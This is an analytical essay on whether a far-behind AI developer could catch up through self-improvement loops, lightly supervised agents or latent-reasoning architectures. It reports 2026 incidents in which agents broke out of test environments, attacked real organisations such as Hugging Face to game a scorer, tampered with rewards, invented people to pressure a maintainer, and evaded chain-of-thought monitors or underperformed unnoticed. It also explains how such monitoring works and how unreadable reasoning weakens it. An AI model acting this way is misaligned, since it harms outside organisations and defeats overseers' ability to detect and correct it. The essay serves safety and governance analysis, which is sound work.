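A company can double its pace with AI's help without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. That also requires the resulting better models to speed up research enough to cause the next increase in pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September before METR's report, attempts the calculation with Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. One point on the index is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The loop sustains itself if

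return to research × gain in research per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The first term is about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last is about 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, the middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research for each point. Claude improved by 16 points from February 2025 to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them up to four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. On these numbers, the gain was below the 15 per cent needed, so the loop was not sustaining itself.

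The result is tentative because it averages over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may be worth more per point. METR's finding makes that more likely. METR also reports no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it says it isn't confident about that.

Even a real acceleration might be brief or narrow. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that one's compute use a hundredfold reduces the total from 100 to 50.5, less than a twofold gain. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, the best possible version is only twice as fast. AI may also become excellent at tasks with quick, clear tests, including parts of its own research, while improving little at messier work. A far-behind developer could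 therefore have a working self-improvement loop and still not have the most capable system overall.

### Leaders run the same loop on more chips

OpenAI and Anthropic are also pursuing recursive self-improvement, with far more chips than a far-behind developer has. If Anthropic runs 30,000 agents, a developer with a tenth of the chips might run 3,000 copies of a model that is probably worse. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but the acceleration may still have required a lot of compute. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

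If r is above 1 for both developers, the one that starts ahead also speeds up first, so the gap in capability widens. On the open market, revenue from a better model widens the gap further by paying for chips and data, but a hidden project has no such income.

If the leader stopped, however, perhaps because an agreement required it to, a developer whose first doubling took 12 months would close a tenfold gap in about 31 months with r = 1.5, compared with 40 months at a steady rate. This assumes that the developer has AI able to do all the research, which nobody has yet. Knowing how the leaders speed up their research would also help a developer catch up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying the company redacted METR's report partly to avoid "handing out a roadmap for others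 to go faster".

### How faults could build up

Most discussion of the loop is about speed. engineering87 (2026), in *When AI Builds Itself*, a post on a personal blog, argues that the more interesting risk is that the loop can also carry errors from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation keeps some desired property, such as reporting its test results honestly, with probability 0.98. If the risk is the same every time and nothing restores a lost property, the chance that it survives thirty generations is

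0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

Thirty generations might not take long. Anthropic finished training three unreleased internal models between July and October 2026. People directed that work, so it was not a self-running loop, but at the same pace thirty generations would take around three years. A developer that changed only the software around a model could get through thirty in days.

The 0.98 figure is invented, and the assumption that every generation runs the same, independent risk is doubtful. Some programmes may be sounder than others. If half of them always keep the property and the other half keep it with probability 0.96 per generation, the average in the first generation is still 0.98, but the chance of keeping the property over thirty generations rises to 0.65. But a model with a slight fault may also build its successor less well. If the risk of loss starts at 2 per cent and grows by a twentieth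 with each generation, the chance falls to about 0.26.

The training method also affects how a fault could pass from one model to the next. Under the standard method, a developer can train each new model from scratch on human writing, so a fault in an old model can reach the new one only through the data, code or rewards the old model helped to produce. A developer with few chips may be unable to train from scratch each time. If it keeps modifying the same weights, a fault from one round remains in the next unless later training happens to remove it. The self-trained models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe in this way, although those experiments covered far fewer than thirty generations.

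People can check each generation and throw away the bad ones. If a test catches nine out of ten losses, and the developer retries whenever it finds one, the chance of an undetected loss falls to about 0.2 per cent a round. The property then has about a 0.94 probability of surviving thirty rounds. So even an imperfect test helps a great deal, and the compounding itself might pose little risk to a programme that kept good tests and earlier versions.

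The benefit depends on the test staying equally good. If the test misses one kind of fault in every generation, a search that keeps whatever passes will tend to accumulate such faults. If the model being improved also writes or runs the test, one fault can damage both the model and the test. The same amount of testing also takes a larger share of a small developer's compute. In one week in July, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research compute for safety work. A developer with a tenth of the compute and the same share for safety could run only a tenth as many tests of the same size, though its model could go wrong in just as many ways.

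## Agents left to work with little human checking

A developer in a hurry can test each new model less, and can also stop checking the individual steps its agents take, such as running a program or sending a message to a stranger. Dropping these checks requires less new science than any other unproven method, because the model can be an ordinary one.

### Who approves which steps

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, grades autonomy on a scale based on the role left to the user.

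| Level | The person's role | Who approves what |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The person makes the decisions and the agent helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | The person and the agent plan together and divide the steps |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the person for advice or preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent acts alone but needs consent for certain steps, usually risky ones |
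| L5 | Observer | Nobody approves any step, though a person may be able to watch or stop the agent |

One product can work at several levels. A company might set up an automated workflow at L1 or L2, choosing each step, and then leave it to run at L5 whenever an email arrives. People may also check less than the official level implies, since a person who approves every request without reading it is really an observer.

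### What a small team gains and still lacks

Approval steps slow agents down, as code review does, and they also take up staff time. Suppose an agent needs ten approvals per task and each takes a reviewer two minutes. One reviewer could then handle 24 tasks in an eight-hour day, and 1,000 tasks a day would need about 42 reviewers. That is manageable for a large company but more than the entire staff of a developer with 30 employees. Removing approvals would let the smaller developer run as many tasks as a company with far more staff.

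A far-behind developer would still need compute to run the agents, and the leader can run many more of them. It would also need a strong model, though not necessarily its own. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate relies on benchmarks, so the lag may be greater on the long, messy tasks that agents do.

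Most agent developers rent a model rather than download one. Almost all the agents in the Index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A rented model usually comes with some of its provider's filters and monitoring, whereas a developer that downloads a model has to supply its own or go without them.

### Three sets of incidents in 2026

The best evidence of what agents do when nobody is watching comes from cybersecurity tests of leading developers' models, and most of it dates from July 2026. In these tests, an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data.

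OpenAI ran its agents in separate closed environments, where they were not supposed to communicate with one another or reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. The main model was unreleased, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity, according to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026).

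The agents were mostly stuck on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. METR concluded that the attack, which did not improve the agents' scores, was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them.

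Working as a group made the agents more capable. One agent handed out about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results. Being in a group also made the agents less restrained. One agent questioned in its written reasoning whether an action was authorised, but took it after another agent posted a go-ahead. A few agents refused to take part.

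The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI's security alert did not come until 19 July. In late May, OpenAI staff had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. It says the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own estimate, as METR's inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

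OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations, using only basic techniques. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left them connected.

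The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognised that its targets were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded again that it was in a simulation, and published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. The newest model, an internal one, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The earliest incident went undetected for about three months, as the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

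The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave seven models open internet access and switched off their developers' cybersecurity filters. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests three days after the behaviour began, within an hour of its first alert, and found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

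### Fewer staff, or weaker agents

These incidents support two opposite predictions about a far-behind developer. One is that it would do worse, because even companies with large security teams failed to notice what their agents were doing. The other is that its agents would do less harm because they are less capable.

Anthropic's work on its training tasks is the best evidence that less checking produces worse agents. In spring 2026, the company was creating tasks for reinforcement learning faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use for problems such as broken setups or rewards for cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company then trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked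 other systems and tampered with its own reward. It had misbehaved less before this training, so greater capability is unlikely to explain the difference. However, Anthropic chose those tasks because they were faulty, and even a careless developer would probably have a better mix.

The case for capability is that a weaker agent would probably have failed to get into Hugging Face, because the attack relied on previously unknown flaws and continued for days. AISI's results support this view only weakly. The other five models misbehaved in none of their 44 runs. There would be almost no chance of that if they misbehaved as often as Mythos 5, in about 21 per cent of runs, but it would happen about a quarter of the time at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of about 3 per cent. These odds are rough because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online.

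A developer with little compute also runs fewer agents, so there are fewer chances for something to go wrong and fewer agents to join in if it does. At Anthropic's rate of one bad run in 23,500, a developer doing 1,000 runs a day would have a bad run about every 23 days, and a developer doing 100 a day would have one about every eight months. The true rate would depend on the model and the tests.

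Anthropic's incidents fit poorly with the view that danger rises with capability. Basic techniques were enough to break into real organisations, and the newest model behaved best. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Capability probably limits how much damage an agent can do, while training and checking affect how often it tries to cause harm and how long it keeps trying. For now, this suggests a leader's unchecked agents are more dangerous than a far-behind developer's. That may not last, because OpenAI expects open models to soon match the capabilities behind the Hugging Face attack. A small developer could then have equally capable agents with fewer people watching them.

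### What agent developers disclose

Developers have published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in the Index, and 23 have no public information about testing by outsiders. Only four have a safety report on the agent itself rather than just its underlying model, and all four come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers disclose any such evaluation for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

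Staufer and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent. They found all eight for Anthropic's Claude Code but only one for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. This fits the idea that smaller developers do less safety work, although a company may run tests without publishing them. The survey provides little evidence about very small teams, because it covers only agents that attract a lot of public interest or come from large or prominent developers.

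OpenClaw, an agent that became popular in early 2026, is an example of what such a team can do. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began it largely by himself in late 2025. It runs on a user's own computer, with access to files and messages, and sends its requests to a language model the user chooses. Within months it had more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Security researchers also found hundreds of malicious add-ons in its public library. Steinberger needed little compute because he didn't have to train a model. But OpenClaw brought him no closer to building a better model than the leaders', and he joined OpenAI in February 2026.

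### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as they hand over more control. An agent needs access to files, accounts and other programs to be useful, but that access also makes its mistakes more harmful. Removing an approval step removes a chance to catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. In 1980, United States warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people prevented a disaster by checking other warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues recommend agents that leave some control with people rather than fully autonomous ones, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code without limits set in advance.

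The strongest argument for letting agents work with little human checking is that people often approve requests without really checking them. A person who sees hundreds of requests a day stops reading them carefully, and Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automatic monitors as false alarms. Limiting what agents can access and having software monitor every action may be safer than asking a person to approve each step.

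This seems right when there are thousands of agents, but people are still needed. A human maintainer stopped the worst attempt in AISI's tests, and AISI says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. The reply also depends on the developer paying for the software and keeping it switched on. A far-behind developer that removed human approval to save money might well cut spending on monitoring too.

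### The pauses, and who could copy them

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

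Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic became the second leading developer to reveal a pause in training. It stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and suspended cybersecurity tests by outside partners. It also built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the incidents were known, it had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

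A poor developer could cut off internet access by default, tell the agent what is out of bounds and confirm that each task is solvable. Anthropic now asks outside testers to take these steps, which cost little and might have prevented its own incidents. Running monitors costs less with fewer agents, so a small developer would pay less for that, but it would save less on building the monitors and repairing faulty training tasks. Investigating an incident is expensive. In six days, METR's team of three used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

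A hidden project can't invite outsiders in. It also couldn't warn a victim without revealing itself, and it couldn't count on victims to raise the alarm, since the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Yet such a project has a strong reason of its own to confine its agents. AISI discovered its incident through unusual traffic leaving its systems, and similar traffic could lead inspectors to a hidden project. The project might therefore keep its agents offline, which would protect outsiders from many accidents even if nobody inside checked the agents' work.

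## Architectures that are hard to inspect

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents had written out their reasoning as they worked. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called these written records one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026). Some newer architectures do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of text, which can save compute but leaves less for people to read.

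### Three ways to check a model

Developers can monitor a model's chain of thought, usually by having another language model read it and flag anything suspicious for a person or a second system to review. This only works if the model reasons in words, so it depends heavily on the architecture.

They can also study the model's internals. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict a fact, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers inside the model. The "logit lens" takes the numbers from partway through a calculation and converts them into words, as the model would at the end. In steering, researchers add a pattern of numbers to the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes. All three methods need access to the weights and may need adapting to a new architecture.

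Developers can test the behaviour of a model with any architecture by giving it tasks and recording what it does. But tests cover only the situations someone thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Developers often find out that a model has recognised a test by reading its chain of thought, so behavioural tests are harder to trust when the model doesn't write out its reasoning.

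### Why transformers write out their reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why reading a transformer's reasoning works at all. The paper states a shared position of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations.

A transformer passes each token up through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can use the results for earlier ones, but a result from the top of the stack can't return to the bottom unless the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. Suppose a model has 50 layers, each layer can do one step, and a problem takes 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before. The model has to write down its progress at least three times. People can usually read these notes because the model learned to write from human text.

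A transformer must write out some of its reasoning to solve a hard enough problem, and it often does so on easier ones too. Reading this reasoning can reveal misbehavior. For example, models that cheat in training have written things like "Let's hack." But a model could write down only the innocent part of its reasoning, and some harmful acts take too little reasoning to require writing any of it down.

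Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's chain of thought fragile and list four threats to it. More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable language, since the training rewards only the final result. Training the chain of thought to look good might make it less honest, and training the final answers to please people could indirectly have a similar effect. A new architecture could also let models reason without writing out their steps. The first three threats can arise even in an ordinary transformer.

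*Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (2025) recommends that developers measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider them before adopting an architecture without readable reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures: legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer needs). Neither measure works for reasoning that isn't written as text.

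### Coconut: feeding thoughts straight back in

An ordinary language model ends each pass through its layers with a hidden state, a long list of numbers. It uses the hidden state to score every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and turns that token back into numbers for the next pass. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Coconut that skips this conversion and uses the hidden state itself as the next input. After feeding back a set number of these hidden states, called "continuous thoughts", the model goes back to words to write its answer.

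A continuous thought can hold far more information than a word. "Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" used GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so choosing one token conveys at most 16 bits. The hidden state of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 16 bits each. The model may not use most of that capacity, but there are no longer any intermediate tokens to monitor.

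Coconut trains the model in stages, starting with worked solutions in words. At stage k, training replaces the first k written steps with k × c continuous thoughts, where c is usually one or two, and scores the model only on the remaining text. The score doesn't depend on whether a continuous thought means the same as the step it replaced. Without these stages, the model did no better at maths than one that answered immediately, so Coconut still needs written reasoning to learn from.

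| Method | School maths, % correct | Tokens | Logic puzzles, % correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 16.5 | 2.2 | 76.7 | 8.2 |
| Writes out its reasoning | 42.9 | 25.0 | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 8.2 | 97.0 | 14.2 |

The strong puzzle result is probably due to the training rather than to latent reasoning, since a version that went through the same training stages without continuous thoughts scored 95.5 per cent. Continuous thoughts clearly helped on the maths problems, but the model still did worse there than one that wrote out its reasoning.

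### Running the same layers again

A model can also reason without words by passing its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) has three parts: a prelude P that turns the text x into numbers, a block R that repeats, and a coda C that turns the result into probabilities for the next token.

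e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

odds = C(s_r)

The state s starts random, and each loop updates it using e. The prelude and coda have two layers each and the repeating block has four, so a run with 32 loops applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight distinct ones. Training used a random number of loops for each batch of text, so users can later choose fewer loops for easy questions and more for hard ones. Unlike Coconut, the model learned from ordinary text and needed no special set of worked solutions.

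An academic team trained this 3.5-billion-weight model in a single run because it couldn't afford a second run at that size. Geiping and colleagues say that a looped model does more calculation per weight, so chips exchange less data during training and can use slower connections. This would suit a hidden project with chips spread across several small sites.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, went further with Ouro, a family of models from ByteDance and several universities. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers up to four times, and it learned to do so during pretraining on 7.7 trillion tokens. After each loop, an exit gate estimates the chance λ that the model should stop there. The chance that it should have stopped by loop t is

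1 − (1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_t)

and the model stops once this passes a threshold the user sets. If the first three estimates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84, so with a threshold of 0.7 the model stops after three loops.

The larger Ouro reasoning model's performance depends heavily on how many loops it runs. On a set of olympiad problems, it solved 19 per cent with one loop and 76 per cent with four. With eight loops, more than it used in training, it solved only 39 per cent.

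Researchers can compare how much of a model's reasoning a monitor would miss under different architectures by counting the layers a calculation can pass through before the model has to write a word.

| Model | Real layers | Layers before a written word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 12 | 12 |
| The same model with six Coconut thoughts | 12 | 84 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model, 32 loops | 8 | 132 |
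| Ouro, 1.4 billion weights, four loops | 24 | 96 |

Geiping and colleagues point out that, with enough loops, a model with few real layers can do longer unwritten calculations than even the largest ordinary transformers. A developer that looped a large model many times could hide much longer calculations. Ouro's reasoning versions still write out a chain of thought between loops, which a monitor can read, but they can do more unwritten computation before each word.

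### What looping saves

The Ouro model with 2.6 billion weights roughly matches ordinary models with 8 billion. That sounds like a threefold saving, but four loops make it do about as much calculation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion weights. When the model is running, the saving is therefore mostly in memory. Even some of that can disappear, because each loop normally needs its own store of notes on the text so far, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. (The Ouro team found that it could keep only the last loop's notes while the model was writing, at almost no cost on one maths test.)

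Looping may save training compute on some kinds of work. Zhu and colleagues compared small models on long chains of arithmetic. A 12-layer transformer got 35 per cent right, while a three-layer one looped four times, using about the same amount of computation, got 92 per cent. Looping didn't help models store facts, as both kinds stored about two bits per weight. Kahn writes that in some studies looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. A 90 per cent saving would only just make up for a tenfold gap in compute, and only if the leader didn't use looping too.

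### A leader's model becomes harder to monitor

The leader, OpenAI, apparently does use looped layers. In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had put them in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

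Days later OpenAI released Astra and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the tests covered both ordinary conditions and conditions in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. When pushed, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks.

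OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and suggests that evasion may be possible mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. It also says that Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A model can evidently become both harder to read and better behaved, though some of the fall in flags could be due to monitors missing more misbehaviour.

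Outsiders can't tell how much of the decrease comes from looping. Pachocki said he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Korbak and colleagues had given one such reason in 2025: as models improve, they can do more in a single pass, so fewer tasks require them to write anything down.

This weakens Premise 4, which compares unproven methods with the standard one. If the leaders' models are also losing readable reasoning, an unreadable model from a far-behind developer is less unusual. The leader may still have more safeguards. OpenAI now runs monitors whenever outside users have Astra use tools, which it says takes significant compute, and blocks internal use of a model until it has passed an alignment evaluation. A developer that chose latent reasoning to save compute would still need compute for checks like these.

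### How soon researchers can look inside

With no text to read, developers would have to rely more on studying a model's internals. Researchers don't always have to start again for a new design. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports an early, broad test on Mamba and RWKV, which both keep a running summary of the text, as MiniMax's linear attention does. The team tried three tools that other researchers had developed for transformers.

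Steering worked, though often more weakly than on transformers of similar size. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in one Mamba model, compared with 0.2 in a transformer trained on the same text. Some behaviours barely changed in either kind of model. Researchers could also steer in a new way, by changing the running summary. This got an RWKV model to tell a story in French when the request was in English.

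A refined version of the logit lens carried over well, showing the model's prediction for the next word becoming more accurate from layer to layer, as in a transformer. For the remaining test, the team trained models to give false answers when a question contained "Bob" and true answers when it contained "Alice". Probes trained only on questions containing "Alice" could often recover the right answers to those containing "Bob", even though the model's output was wrong.

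The tools probably transferred because these models have much in common with transformers. They learn from similar text, and each layer adds a small correction to a shared list of numbers. Their running summaries also pass from token to token within a layer, not from the top layer back to the bottom, so the models should still need to write out long reasoning. SpikingBrain, which began as a transformer, may be similarly easy to study.

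Diffusion language models start with a passage of blanks, guess many of the missing words at once, and fill in the rest over several rounds. A monitor can read the unfinished drafts, but the answer may appear before the reasoning that is supposed to support it, so the drafts may be a poor record of how the model reached it.

Latent reasoning is harder to study, but some early results are encouraging. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied Coconut and a similar method, CODI. In one example, a woman solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers converted Coconut's continuous thoughts into words, the top results included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the total, in order. Across the models, they found a complete correct solution in the thoughts for 65 to 93 per cent of correctly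 answered problems if they also counted numbers from the question. Solutions borrowed from other problems appeared at most 8 per cent of the time, so the match is unlikely to be chance.

They then altered a number in the question to see whether the decoded step changed as it should. In 93 per cent of the smaller Coconut model's correct answers, every step passed at least one of three such checks, and in 67 per cent every step passed all three. The method worked much less well on wrong answers, and on a larger Coconut model the share fell by up to 49 percentage points. That is a bad sign for monitoring, which matters most when a capable model goes wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that the thoughts may be readable only because the models learned from written solutions. The thoughts of models like Ouro, which learn latent reasoning in pretraining, might not be readable.

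Even a readable pattern in a model's latent thoughts may not explain its answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated earlier analyses and added control models, including one that replaced the thoughts Coconut feeds back into itself with fixed filler tokens. The controls showed many of the patterns that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of latent reasoning. When the team removed Coconut's thoughts, its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent, so it was using them there, but its accuracy on logic puzzles hardly changed (98.0 to 97.8). One variant of Coconut did better at arithmetic without its thoughts. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a pattern counts as an explanation only if changing it changes the model's behaviour and suitable controls don't show it.

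It seems reasonable to expect the loss of insight to last a few months for designs close to a transformer. A trustworthy account of latent reasoning would probably take well over a year, even for models with about a billion weights or fewer. Paulo and colleagues had several inspection tools working on Mamba about four months after it appeared. Dilgren and Wiegreffe systematically decoded Coconut 16 months after it appeared, and two months later Aswal and colleagues showed that the patterns found this way can mislead. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) says that earlier studies had found shortcuts and compressed steps in CODI but couldn't explain how or why they arise.

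These times also depend on developers publishing their models. Hao and colleagues released Coconut's code, and university researchers did much of the later work. If a hidden project invented its own architecture, outsiders couldn't start studying it, and the project would have to assign some of its few researchers to that work.

### Two very small models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, introduced by Guan Wang and colleagues in 2025, made small, unusual architectures look especially promising. It has only 27 million weights and writes no chain of thought. One part of the network updates slowly and is meant to plan, another updates quickly and works out details, and the whole model goes over its answer several times. Its developers reported a score of 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Some much larger language models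 scored lower at the time.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, checked the model on puzzles its developers hadn't seen. It scored 32 per cent on these and only 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed parts of the model to find out what produced the result. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points, so the two-speed design contributed little. Going over the answer repeatedly mattered much more, and a single extra round added about 13 points. The model had also trained on the worked examples that come with the test puzzles. Trained on those alone, it still scored about 31 per cent on the public set, compared with 41 per cent for the full version. This suggests that it mostly learned those particular puzzles.

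Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, also from 2025, supports this reading. It dropped the hierarchy, replacing the two parts with one network of 7 million weights that repeatedly improves its answer, and it scored higher than the larger original. She reported 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize measured about 40 and 6 per cent.

For a developer with few chips, these are impressive results from very little compute. But both models solve only the kinds of puzzle they train on and can't hold a conversation or write software, so they provide little evidence about whether a small model could be broadly capable. They also show how easily a developer can be wrong about why its own model works. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of the larger model's internals, appeared about 15 months after the model.

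### How much there is to lose

One objection is that researchers understand so little about transformers that they would lose almost nothing by switching to another architecture. Korbak and colleagues support part of this objection, saying that turning the study of internals into a reliable way to oversee AI agents will take further breakthroughs. Written reasoning can mislead too. Zhu and colleagues could predict an ordinary reasoning model's final answer almost perfectly from its internal state, and infer that the written reasoning hardly affected the answer. By contrast, only 361 of Ouro's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions were the same after the second loop as after the fourth. Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's latent steps are therefore a more faithful record of how it reaches an answer.

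That evidence shows that the loops affect the model's answers, but not that a person could tell why an answer changed. For monitoring, a readable record that is sometimes incomplete may be more useful than a faithful one that nobody can read. Unreadable reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to bad behaviour. On a test of 330 harmful requests, the larger Ouro reasoning model gave the worst kind of answer about once, and an ordinary reasoning model did so about three times. These counts are too small to show a difference between the models, and the test measures refusals, not hidden aims.

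The reply is fairly persuasive about probes and similar tools, which nobody yet relies on to catch a misbehaving agent. It is much less persuasive about chains of thought, which have already helped developers catch cheating in training and reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. What a far-behind developer loses by adopting latent reasoning therefore depends mostly on whether it would have read written chains of thought. A developer that didn't monitor its agents would lose little at first, but more after an accident, when it needed to find out what had happened.

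## The argument that a far cheaper method is waiting to be found

Evolutionary search and self-improving agents both rely on language models that someone has already spent heavily to train, and looped layers seem to save at most a factor of ten. None of these seems enough for a far-behind developer to overtake the leader. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks a method exists that would be enough, and that it needs so few chips that the leader's advantage would hardly matter.

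He made the case in two posts in June 2025. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a small group could go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two years, and perhaps much faster. (People who study AI risk have long called such a sudden leap "foom".) *Foom & Doom 2* argues that the system would be ruthless unless someone first made a conceptual breakthrough in alignment. Byrnes holds a minority view, since he estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead continuously to superintelligence. If he is right, Premises 3 and 4 are both true, because an attempt with little compute could produce a powerful system, and that system would be less safe than the leader's.

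### The cortex as proof

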